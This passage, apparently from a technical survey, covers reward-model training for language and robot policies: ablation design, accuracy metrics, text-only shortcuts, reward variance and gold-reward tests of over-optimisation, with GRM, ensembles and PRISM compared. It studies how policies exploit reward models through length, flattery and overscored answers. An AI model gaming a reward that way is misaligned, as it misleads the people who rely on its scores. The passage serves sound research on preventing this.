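The training text was 3.6 trillion tokens written by 184 language models and language model checkpoints. Training on it teaches the network to distinguish between writers, but not which writer is better. The network learns that in a second stage, from people's rankings of three answers to a prompt. The best answer becomes the reference, and the network learns to score the second-best above the worst when it compares each with the reference. During reinforcement learning, the policy earns more reward the closer its answer is to a good reference answer.

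An ablation separated the effect of pretraining from the effect of the reference. The figures are average scores on 20 benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter policy, which scored 56.49 before reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no reference answer | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| With a reference answer | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| With a reference answer and POLAR pretraining | 62.60 | 63.18 |

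Pretraining added 3.2 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger one. The models without it were still competitive at predicting human preferences, so testing accuracy alone would have missed much of the benefit. POLAR takes a lot of compute and needs a reference answer for every prompt. Dou and colleagues did not try the same objective as an auxiliary loss during the final stage, so their results do not show that a separate stage is better than joint training. They also worked only with text. For robots, the equivalent would be a large collection of behaviour from many policies in the same situations, which is much harder to produce than text.

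Reward models for images and video usually start from a large pretrained vision-language model, and auxiliary losses can still improve them. Yang and colleagues' critique loss and Liang and colleagues' preference loss both did, and both added information about quality that general pretraining is unlikely to supply. In Roy and colleagues' study, however, adding an image-text matching loss to a model already pretrained to match images with text lowered its accuracy.

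That pattern suggests leaving general skills to the earlier stage and using joint training for information about how well the task is going, but it has exceptions. Plain captions, which contain no judgement of quality, produced about half of Yang and colleagues' gain, and Roy and colleagues' matching term acted directly on the reward, where it could do more damage than through a separate head. None of these models had been through a stage like POLAR's, so an auxiliary loss might add less to a network already trained to compare behaviour on a large scale.

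## Measuring the effect on reward accuracy

Suppose a developer adds a matching loss to a reward model and its accuracy rises from 75% to 78%. The loss may have helped, but the new model may also have trained on more recordings, had more rounds of tuning or started from a luckier random seed. An ablation tests whether the loss caused the gain by training the model with and without it while keeping everything else the same.

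### The ablation to run

The reward models trained with and without the auxiliary loss should start from the same pretrained weights and use the same reward labels, recordings and image augmentation. Augmentation can easily hide the effect of a loss. In Alakuijala and colleagues' work, it raised accuracy more than the ranking loss did. If the auxiliary loss comes with its own recordings, the model without that loss should still train on those recordings with the remaining losses, as Nie and colleagues did in their control.

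Compute is harder to equalise, because an auxiliary loss makes each training step slower. The developer can compare the two versions after the same number of steps and again after the same computing time. If the loss helps only when the number of steps is equal, training longer without it would work as well. The developer also needs to try the same number of hyperparameter settings for each version, so that neither gets more chances at a high score.

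When there are several losses, removing them one at a time can be misleading. Here is an invented example:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reward loss only | 72% |
| With matching | 76% |
| With behavioural cloning | 76% |
| With both | 77% |

Removing either loss from the full model lowers reward accuracy by one point, while removing both lowers it by five. The encoder probably learns much the same thing from each loss, so the developer could keep whichever takes less compute.

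Three auxiliary losses, each either on or off, give eight combinations. Testing every combination with five seeds and four label budgets takes 160 training runs. A plan with fewer runs is to test all eight combinations at the smallest label budget, then test only the model with all three losses and the model with none at the larger budgets.

The label budgets matter because an auxiliary loss should help most when labels are few. Metcalf and colleagues, for instance, found that next-state prediction gave large gains at 50 labels and mostly small ones at 1,000. A developer with 100,000 comparisons could train the reward model with and without the loss on 1,000, 10,000 and all 100,000, testing on the same held-out pairs each time. If the two versions are about equally accurate at 100,000, the loss isn't worth keeping for this model, however much it helped at 1,000.

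Researchers ablating a reward loss have to retrain the reward model for each of several seeds, because training is noisy. When Nie and colleagues trained policies on a reward model that used time labels alone, success on one task averaged 37.0% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 25.4 points. Those seeds varied the policy's environment but not the reward model. The confidence intervals that Nie and colleagues report for reward accuracy also describe a single trained model and, as they point out, leave out the variation from training another.

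### Four measures of accuracy

Pair accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the preferred item higher:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_n^{w}) > r(x_n^{l})\big]$$

Here $x_n^w$ is the preferred item of pair $n$, $x_n^l$ is the other one, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Pair accuracy ignores the size of the reward difference, so a difference of 0.001 counts as much as a difference of 5. It also depends heavily on the choice of pairs, because a successful attempt is easy to rank against an obvious failure, but two attempts by the same half-trained policy may not be easy to rank.

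Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. When failures are rare, half of this average depends on very few episodes. With DeepMind's 2020 human recordings, for example, a test set of 1,000 episodes would contain about 67 failures. If the model labels 70% of those correctly, the standard error is 5.6 points, which alone gives the balanced accuracy a standard error of 2.8 points. Balanced accuracy also requires a threshold between success and failure, and it doesn't show how far the model's scores are from that threshold.

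Value-order correlation (VOC) is the rank correlation between a model's scores and the order of the frames in a successful video. If no scores are tied,

$$\text{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_t d_t^2}{T(T^2-1)}$$

where $T$ is the number of frames and $d_t$ is the difference between frame $t$'s position in time and its position when the frames are sorted by score. Scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 put the second and third frames in the wrong order, which gives a VOC of 0.8. A clock would get a perfect 1. VOC therefore cannot show whether the model notices a dropped cup, and it can even disagree with pair accuracy about the same task. In the comparison by Roy and colleagues, the LIV loss reached a VOC of 0.80 on opening a drawer, but picked the better of two moments only 48% of the time.

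EPIC distance, which Koussios and colleagues used to evaluate SAFT, compares a learned reward with the true one. It first puts both rewards into a standard form that removes shaping, meaning added rewards of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a step, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Adding such terms doesn't change which policy is best. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards, the distance is

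$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. SAFT lowers the distance on CartPole from 0.43 to 0.28, which corresponds to a rise in correlation from 0.63 to 0.85. Computing the distance requires the true reward, which normally exists only in a simulator. EPIC also averages over a chosen set of situations, so it can miss a large error in a rare situation that a policy later learns to reach often.

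### How many test pairs are enough

Return to the model whose accuracy rose from 75% to 78%, and suppose the test set has 1,000 pairs. If the two results came from independent tests, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{1000} + \frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{1000}} = 0.019$$

or 1.9 points. The 95% interval for the gain would run from −0.7 to 6.7 points, so the loss might have done nothing.

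However, both models judged the same pairs. A pair that both got right, or both got wrong, contributes nothing to the difference. Suppose that only one model was right on 10% of the pairs. For a gain of 3 points, the model with the loss must have been the only correct one on 65 pairs, and the other model on 35. The standard error is now

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 - 0.03^2}{1000}} = 0.010$$

or 1.0 point, and the interval runs from about 1 to 5. Independent tests would need around 3,600 pairs for each model to be this precise. All the developer has to do is save each model's answer to each pair.

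This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs of moments from the same video are not, because a model that misreads the scene will get many of them wrong. The developer can account for this by resampling whole videos instead of single pairs when estimating the error.

Mistakes in the test labels also shrink the measured gain. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), from the DeepMind team behind the simulated house, reports that human raters reached close to 90% balanced accuracy on a set of reference episodes. If a share $e$ of pair labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of $e + (1-2e)a$. With $e = 0.1$, a perfect model scores 90%, and a true gain of 3 points is measured as 2.4.

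These estimates leave out variation between training runs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds, comparing one run of each version adds 2.1 points of standard error. The total standard error rises from 1.0 to 2.3 points, which makes the 3-point gain inconclusive again. With five runs of each version, the total falls to about 1.4.

### Does the reward depend on both inputs?

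A reward model can do well on these measures while ignoring the images or the instruction. Three simple tests can reveal this.

- Change the instruction and keep the video. The reward for a success should fall when "put the duck on the bed" becomes "put the duck under the bed", but a paraphrase should leave it almost unchanged.
- Blank the images. If pair accuracy hardly drops, the model is judging by the words.
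- Replace the video with one from another episode. These images are realistic, whereas a blank frame is unlike anything in training and may change the reward just because it is strange.

It isn't enough for the reward to change, though. Consider an invented model that adds a score for the video to a score for the instruction and never compares the two:

| | "Put the duck on the bed" | "Put the balls in a row" |
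|---|---|---|
| Video of the duck | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Video of the balls | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The model gives the video of the balls a higher reward with the duck instruction than with its own. A test that starts only from the duck video and its own instruction misses this error, because changing either one lowers the reward. Testing in both directions catches it. The two matched pairs should have a higher total reward than the two mismatched pairs, but here both totals are 1.1.

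DeepMind's 2020 group tried the first test on its discriminator, which was trained with a matching loss. In one episode, the agent followed an instruction to put the white robot on the bed, and the discriminator gave positive reward around the moments when the agent found the robot and put it down. The group then reran the discriminator on the same recording but changed the robot's colour in the instruction (to red according to the text of *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, but blue according to a caption). The room had no robot of that colour, and the reward stayed low for most of the episode. In both versions, the reward was high at the start, before the agent had received its instruction.

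This result is encouraging, but it comes from one episode, and the discriminator wasn't compared with one trained without matching. The altered instruction also named an object that wasn't there, so recognising names and colours was enough to pass. An instruction to take the white robot off the bed would have been a harder test.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tests its reward model in a similar way, by replacing an agent's correct answers with wrong ones. In the one episode shown, the reward turned negative, and it was lower for incoherent answers than for plausible mistakes. However, the model had trained on examples with shuffled replies, so this test was close to its training data.

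Test results should be broken down by type of task, because a reward model that ignores the images could look acceptable on a test set made up mostly of questions. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, an agent without vision answered questions reasonably well, probably because many questions have only a few likely answers, but it failed almost completely at following instructions.

### Text-only shortcuts in multimodal reward models

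Li and colleagues, whose reward models for answers about images were described earlier, ran the most thorough tests of this kind. Removing the images hardly affected accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data, but the models did much worse on other sources. To find out why, Li and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on the same comparisons without images. They used this text-only copy to divide each test set from another source into pairs it judged correctly and pairs it misjudged.

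The standard model, which received the images, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only copy got wrong. Across the six combinations of training and test data, the gap ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points. A gap this large suggests that the two models were using many of the same cues in the wording, although some gap would appear anyway because most models get certain difficult or mislabelled pairs wrong.

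Their remedy is to train the text-only copy alongside the main model and give each comparison the weight

$$\frac{L_{\text{text-only}}}{L_{\text{main}} + L_{\text{text-only}}}$$

where the two losses are Bradley-Terry losses on that comparison. If the text-only loss is 0.1 and the main loss is 0.3, the words give the answer away and the weight is 0.25. If the losses are 1.2 and 0.4, the image probably matters and the weight is 0.75. The weights count as constants in backpropagation, and the developer discards the text-only copy after training.

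This produced the 10.4-point gain reported earlier on other sources. Accuracy on the original sources fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%, as we would expect if the model had stopped relying on a shortcut that worked there. Smaller models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on other sources.

They also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers from a vision-language model. GPT-4o graded the choices on three sets of questions, and reweighting led to better choices on all three. The table shows two of them, MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench. Without selection, the answers scored 43.4 on MM-Vet and 73.3 on LLaVA-Bench.

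| Training data | Standard model's accuracy on the same source | MM-Vet, standard | MM-Vet, reweighted | LLaVA-Bench, standard | LLaVA-Bench, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 49.0 | 50.2 | 80.5 | 84.7 |
| POVID | 100.0% | 46.7 | 47.3 | 69.6 | 73.8 |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 39.9 | 44.5 | 73.1 | 79.6 |

The model with perfect accuracy on its own test set chose answers on LLaVA-Bench that were worse than those obtained without selection. An ablation that tests only on data from the training source could therefore make the worse version look better.

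Reweighting is a useful baseline to compare with an auxiliary loss in an ablation. It addresses the same problem as matching and needs no mismatched pairs, but it requires training a second model.

### What the benchmarks compare

*DT2IT-MRM* (2026) lists three main benchmarks for reward models that judge answers about images. Multimodal RewardBench has 4,711 comparisons, VL-RewardBench has 1,247 and MM-RLHF-RewardBench has 170. At an accuracy of 85%, the standard error on the smallest is 2.7 points, so most of the gains reported for auxiliary losses are too small to detect on it.

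The method of averaging can also change the gap between two models' scores. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports that, of two 7-billion-parameter models, Skywork-VL-Reward got 73.0% of VL-RewardBench right and IXC-2.5-Reward got 66.2%. When each category of question has equal weight, the scores are 68.8% and 68.6%. For video, *You Only Judge Once* reports that its best model picked the best of four answers 50.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

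For robots, RoboRewardBench has 2,831 episodes that people scored from 1 to 5, and its measure is the average absolute error. The best error was 0.665 in January 2026. In October, Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, presented an open reward model from NVIDIA with an error of 0.400. They compared it with general-purpose models on four measures:

| Model | Error on scores from 1 to 5 | Ranking of attempts | VOC | Moments of failure found |
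|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 0.400 | 0.720 | 0.996 | 53.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.554 | 0.823 | 0.997 | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.682 | 0.635 | 0.997 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.780 | 0.642 | 0.993 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.833 | 0.633 | 0.986 | 11.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.871 | 0.488 | 0.971 | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.882 | 0.631 | 0.986 | 0.3% |

The ranking and VOC columns use recordings unlike Flora's training data, and 1 is a perfect score in both. The models have similar VOC scores, although all but one of them missed at least 88% of the failure moments. The last column favours Flora somewhat, because it comes from NVIDIA's own benchmark of 40 episodes and Flora had trained on action-quality labels from human annotators. Flora also labelled about 11% of normal moments as failures.

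Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested this weakness more directly. They labelled 1,117 videos of real robots and built tests in which the usual signs of success are misleading. In some, the robot makes the right movement but doesn't get the intended effect, puts the object in the wrong place, or achieves the goal and then undoes it. In others, no camera shows the decisive moment. The best of 27 reward models ranked complete attempts well enough to select or filter them. But their moment-by-moment scores correlated more closely with how far along the attempt was than with the state of the task, and none signalled that the decisive view was missing.

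These benchmarks compare finished systems that differ in data, size and architecture as well as in their losses, so they don't isolate the effect of the training objective. For example, *Learning What Matters* reports a VL-RewardBench score of 50.2% for the published *MM-RLHF* reward model, while *BaseReward* reports 62.8% for the same design trained on that paper's own data.

Liang and colleagues trained a version of *Robometer* on only the *RoboReward* data. Its error of 0.75 was lower than that of the 4-billion-parameter *RoboReward* model. This comparison controls for training data but not for every other difference between the two systems.

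*Robo2Process* (2026) gave existing *RoboReward* models extra training in understanding the steps of a robot's task, which resembles using an auxiliary loss. Errors fell on one of the benchmark's two data sources. On the other, the 4-billion-parameter model's error fell from 1.089 to 1.046, but the 8-billion-parameter model's error rose from 0.996 to 1.018. The paper also found that models that understood these steps better tended to make smaller reward errors, with a rank correlation of 0.82 across 11 models. It suggests a causal link, but stronger models may simply be better at both.

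A developer can still use a benchmark to study a loss by testing the same model trained with and without it. The difference between the two scores matters more than the model's position on the leaderboard.

### Why an accurate reward may train a policy slowly

Even a real gain in accuracy may not produce a better policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that the spread of the rewards matters too. For a policy $\pi$ and a prompt $x$, they define the reward variance as

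$$V = \text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where $y$ is an answer that the policy might write. Suppose a reward model gives four typical answers 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, in the right order. Its pair accuracy on them is 100%, but the policy gains almost nothing by preferring the best to the worst. Multiplying every reward by 100 would increase $V$ without making the model more informative, so the researchers first put all reward models on the same overall scale.

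Researchers have proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Dividing the variance by eight therefore doubles this minimum time. The limit applies to both the true reward and the learned one, however accurate the reward model is. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

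The experiment used five reward models trained for a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. A larger reward model served as the true reward. The training pairs came from the policy's own answers or from an existing dataset, in different proportions. The experiment also included a reward that ranked every answer correctly but left smaller gaps between the scores.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
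|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, scores squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, one of the learned rewards worked better than the true reward. Across the six rewards other than the true one, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the policy's true improvement after one pass through the prompts. Accuracy, averaged over both kinds of answers, had a correlation of −0.40, though the negative sign depends partly on the squeezed reward, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. The average of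 variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy still matters, especially in longer training, where an inaccurate reward eventually stops helping or does harm. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in learned reward for every policy, but the true reward didn't rise correspondingly because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed by policy, so a single benchmark score cannot identify the best model for every policy.

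*RoboReward* reports a result that seems to conflict with this one, but the two are compatible. It trained policies on three simulated robot tasks with different checkpoints of a reward model, and the policies did better when the reward model was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.83. However, it measured accuracy by the average error on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that scored every attempt near 3 would have a large error, even if it ranked the attempts perfectly. *RoboReward* also trained each policy until it stopped improving, so a slow start mattered less.

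The same work found that policies trained faster with a learned progress score than with a learned success-or-failure score. One possible explanation is that the progress score gives rewards more variance. A robot that rarely succeeds gets the same success score for almost every attempt, but its progress score is still higher for a near miss than for an attempt that made little progress.

An auxiliary loss can change the variance of the rewards as well as their accuracy. An invariance loss, for example, could shrink reward differences that the policy needs, unless a second term keeps different situations apart, as in SAFT. An ablation should therefore report each version's pair accuracy and reward variance, with the rewards on a common scale. It should measure both on the same attempts, made by the policy that will train on those rewards.

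Training a policy with each version of the reward model is the most direct way to test usefulness, but it measures accuracy poorly. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* points out that the result also depends on how the policy explores, its architecture and how the environment resets. If the developer only wants to pick the best of several finished attempts, a perfect ranking is enough, and the spread of the rewards doesn't matter.

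## Testing whether the reward holds up when it is optimised

A reward model can do well on every accuracy test and still fail when a policy is optimised against it, because optimisation can lead to behaviour that the model scores too highly. To learn whether an auxiliary loss helps, a developer has to optimise a policy against the reward model and measure true quality throughout.

### The gold-reward test

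Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judgement by using the gold reward introduced earlier, and most later work copies their procedure.

1. Choose a large reward model as the gold reward. Theirs had 6 billion parameters.
2. Have a policy write two answers to each prompt, and label the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They labelled 100,000 pairs and held out a tenth of them.
3. Train a smaller reward model on these labels. Theirs ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
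4. Optimise the smaller model's score, with increasing strength.
5. Record the average gold reward at each strength, and never train on it.

To test an auxiliary loss, the developer runs steps 3 to 5 with the loss and again without it.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection. The policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The policy's weights stay the same, but the selected answers differ from its usual ones, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures by how much. If no two answers have the same score, the winner's percentile $u$ among the policy's answers has the density $nu^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

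$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence is 0 for one answer, 1.8 for 16, 5.0 for 405 and 10.0 for 60,000. Once $n$ is large, each further unit of divergence takes about 2.7 times as many answers.

Writing $d$ for the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $b$ sets how soon the improvement turns into a loss. They chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gold reward is $a^2/4b$.

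Here is an invented case in which an auxiliary loss leaves $a$ at 1 and lowers $b$ from 0.20 to 0.15:

| | $b = 0.20$ | $b = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward with 405 answers | 1.24 | 1.49 |
| Peak at $d =$ | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Answers per prompt at the peak | about 1,400 | about 182,000 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.67 |

The auxiliary loss raises the best achievable quality by a third, but getting the full gain takes 130 times as many answers. A test that stopped at 405 answers would show that the loss helps, but it would end before quality started to decline with either version.

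For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve, $d(a - b\ln d)$. Reinforcement learning also needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation across the two methods. A comparison of two reward models should therefore use the same optimisation method for both.

Random error in the learned reward cannot by itself explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the learned score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting high scores then partly selects for noise, and the real share of the apparent gain is

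$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of the gain in the learned score is a gain in true quality. True quality rises more slowly than the learned score, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that true quality declines only if the noise has a different distribution or there is another kind of error. An auxiliary loss that only averaged out careless ratings would narrow the gap between true quality and the learned score. To prevent a decline, it would probably have to make scores more accurate for behaviour unlike anything in the labelled data.

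The number of labels also limits how much optimisation is worthwhile. Aouad and colleagues, whose ceiling on improvement from $M$ comparisons appeared earlier, proved a joint ceiling for a divergence of $K$:

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

With $p = 0.5$, the ceiling stops rising at a divergence of 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons and 13.8 for a million, and optimising further can only add risk. A gold-reward test should therefore cover a range of divergences, because one version of a reward model can be ahead of another at a divergence of 3 and behind it at 10.

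### Why validation loss cannot replace the test

Measuring the loss on held-out comparisons takes much less compute than optimising a policy. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found what they called weak evidence for this.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) shows in an appendix that validation loss doesn't always predict whether a reward model will over-optimise. The researchers trained five reward models of 44 million parameters on the same correct labels, varying only the initial weights of the reward head and the order of the data. Their validation losses were close together, but the model with the worst loss didn't over-optimise under best-of-n selection, while others with better losses did.

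These findings are compatible. Large differences in model size or data affect both validation loss and robustness, so the two are correlated. But validation loss is little help in predicting robustness among models that are nearly alike, and an ablation of an auxiliary loss usually compares such models.

For example, suppose a reward model gives an absurdly high score to one answer in a thousand. A test set of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 answers, about two of which have the error, so it lowers accuracy by 0.2 points at most. Best-of-16 selection picks such an answer for 1.6% of prompts, best-of-405 for 33%, and best-of-1,000 for 63%. Reinforcement learning can be worse, because the policy learns to produce such answers more often.

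Random seeds alone can thus decide whether a model over-optimises, so this test needs several seeds of each version, just as accuracy tests do.

### A text loss under optimisation

The most direct test of an auxiliary loss comes from Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. (They are not the group behind *Joint Reward Modeling*.) Their method, GRM, keeps the language model's word-prediction layer and adds a reward head that uses the same encoder vectors. The loss is

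$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_R + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.01$$

They tried three versions of the text loss. One is the DPO loss described earlier. Another is DPO without the reference model, which saves memory. The third imitates the preferred answer $y_w$ alone:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\ln\sigma\big(0.1 \ln p(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

For all except very short answers, this loss is ordinary imitation with a smaller weight. If the log probability of the whole answer is −100, the loss is 10.00005, a tenth of the usual next-word loss of 100. The effective weight on the summed word losses is thus about 0.001. For a 200-word answer, that equals a weight of 0.2 on the average word loss. Yang and colleagues also tried the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.001, and it worked about as well. Weights of $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ both gave worse results on unfamiliar data than values in between.

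The table shows the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter reward model trained on different amounts of Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons. GRM uses the imitation loss here. The training data included neither HHH-Alignment, which tests judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, nor MT-Bench, which contains human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Training pairs | Unified-Feedback, without | With | HHH-Alignment, without | With | MT-Bench, without | With |
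|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 66.1% | 69.0% | 65.1% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | 68.8% | 71.5% | 70.3% | 78.7% | 69.1% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.2% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 71.2% | 73.4% |

The gain on familiar data shrank from 2.9 points to 1.1 as labels increased, but the gain on unfamiliar data shrank much less. GRM trained on 40,000 pairs was more accurate on both unfamiliar tests than the ordinary model trained on 400,000. For a 7-billion-parameter model with a linear reward head, the auxiliary loss raised the average RewardBench score from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000 pairs, and from 76.3% to 79.5% with 400,000.

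The choice of text loss mattered only when labels were scarce. With 400,000 pairs, the three versions scored within a point of each other on every test in the table. With 40,000, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 71.6% for DPO, 76.6% for DPO without a reference model and 78.7% for imitation.

Yang and colleagues also ran much of the test proposed earlier for whether a text loss merely preserves what the model learned in pretraining. They replaced the preferred answers with unrelated web pages, books and scientific papers. With 400,000 comparison pairs, this text helped about as much as the preferred answers. With 40,000, it produced half of the gain on HHH-Alignment (4.2 of 8.4 points) and nearly all of the gain on MT-Bench. Preservation therefore seems to explain much of the benefit. The text loss helped even though they trained these models with adapters, so adapters alone did not provide the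 same protection.

For the gold-reward test, Yang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to label 20,000 comparisons. They trained reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on these comparisons, then used the trained models to select among up to 405 answers from a 2-billion-parameter policy. They shifted all scores to start at zero. With the 7-billion-parameter models, the gold reward reached about 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 without it. For some of the other methods, the gold reward levelled off or fell once the divergence passed 4, while the learned reward kept rising.

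They also trained the policy by reinforcement learning, using PPO with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The gold reward began to fall early with ordinary reward models, but with GRM it rose along with the learned reward. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 100 prompts. With the smaller reward models, it chose the policy trained with GRM 68% of the time and the one trained with the ordinary reward 27% of the time. With the larger models, the figures were 73% and 21%.

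Finally, they flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. Over-optimisation worsened for most methods, but GRM's gold reward still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards, in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning.

These results are strong but have some limits. Selection stopped at 405 answers, which in the invented case above is too early to see a decline. The gold reward model was no larger than the larger learned one, and both started from versions of the same Mistral model. The text loss keeps the encoder close to that starting point, which could make the learned model agree with the gold one for reasons unrelated to quality. The 2-billion-parameter reward models don't have this problem because they started from a Gemma model. Real annotators' mistakes also aren't random flips, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

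### Later comparisons

GRM gave less protection against over-optimisation when *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) re-tested it alongside its own method, SMORM, which trains one encoder on both comparisons and separate ratings of several qualities. Under PPO, gold reward rose and then fell with both GRM and the ordinary reward model, though it rose faster with GRM. With SMORM, it rose throughout. On unfamiliar prompts with a stronger model, neither GRM nor the ordinary reward model showed clear over-optimisation, so an auxiliary loss had little to prevent in that setting.

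Both studies found that the text loss raised the gold reward early on, but their later results differ. One possible explanation is that GRM moves the peak in gold reward further out without removing it, and that the re-test optimised the policy past that peak. The re-test also came from the developers of a competing method, as did the original comparison with ensembles.

SMORM supports the case for auxiliary losses, since it adds a second objective to training on comparisons. But it needs ratings of separate qualities, which take annotators time to produce, while GRM's text loss uses only the answers already in the comparisons.

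*GRAM*, which trains the reward model to generate responses before it sees any preferences, reports a similar pattern. Under PPO, the gold reward fell early with competing reward models but kept rising with GRAM's. This suggests that learning to generate responses can also help when it comes as an earlier training stage.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise the reward model for relying on shortcuts. Their method, PRISM, measures features such as an answer's length and how much it flatters the user, and adds two terms to the loss. One is the squared correlation, within each batch, between the reward and each feature. A correlation of 0.5 with length would add 0.25 to the loss before weighting. PRISM brought the correlations with length, tone and flattery close to zero, but a developer has to list the shortcuts in advance.

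PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, against 87.0% for a GRM model of the same size. The GRM figures are identical to those Yang and colleagues reported, so GRM was probably not retrained on PRISM's data for this comparison. Ye and colleagues also found that PRISM led to better policies, but they selected from only eight answers, which gives a KL divergence of 1.2, and did not track a gold reward as optimisation increased.

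### Ensembles, bottlenecks and fresh labels

A developer can also defend against over-optimisation by training several reward models and distrusting answers on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five, with different seeds, and combined their scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ in three ways:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\text{Var}(R_i)$$

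Suppose three models give one answer scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and all three give a second answer 0.6. The first answer has the higher mean, 0.63 to 0.60. The second has the higher worst-case score, 0.60 to 0.20, and also scores higher under the uncertainty penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$, 0.60 to 0.59.

In best-of-n tests with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold reward by about 30% with correct labels and 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. Averaging the models' scores still led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken model can raise the average. The worst-case and uncertainty methods did not over-optimise.

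Under PPO, the two cautious methods prevented over-optimisation completely only when combined with a small penalty on divergence, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. The gains from ensembles added to those from larger reward models and more data.

Yang and colleagues compared GRM with ensembles of three. These are accuracies on unfamiliar data with the 2-billion-parameter model:

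| Test | Training pairs | One ordinary model | Ensemble of three (mean) | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH-Alignment | 40,000 | 70.3% | 72.2% | 78.7% |
| HHH-Alignment | 400,000 | 73.4% | 76.8% | 79.8% |
| MT-Bench | 40,000 | 69.1% | 71.1% | 73.0% |
| MT-Bench | 400,000 | 71.2% | 73.7% | 73.4% |

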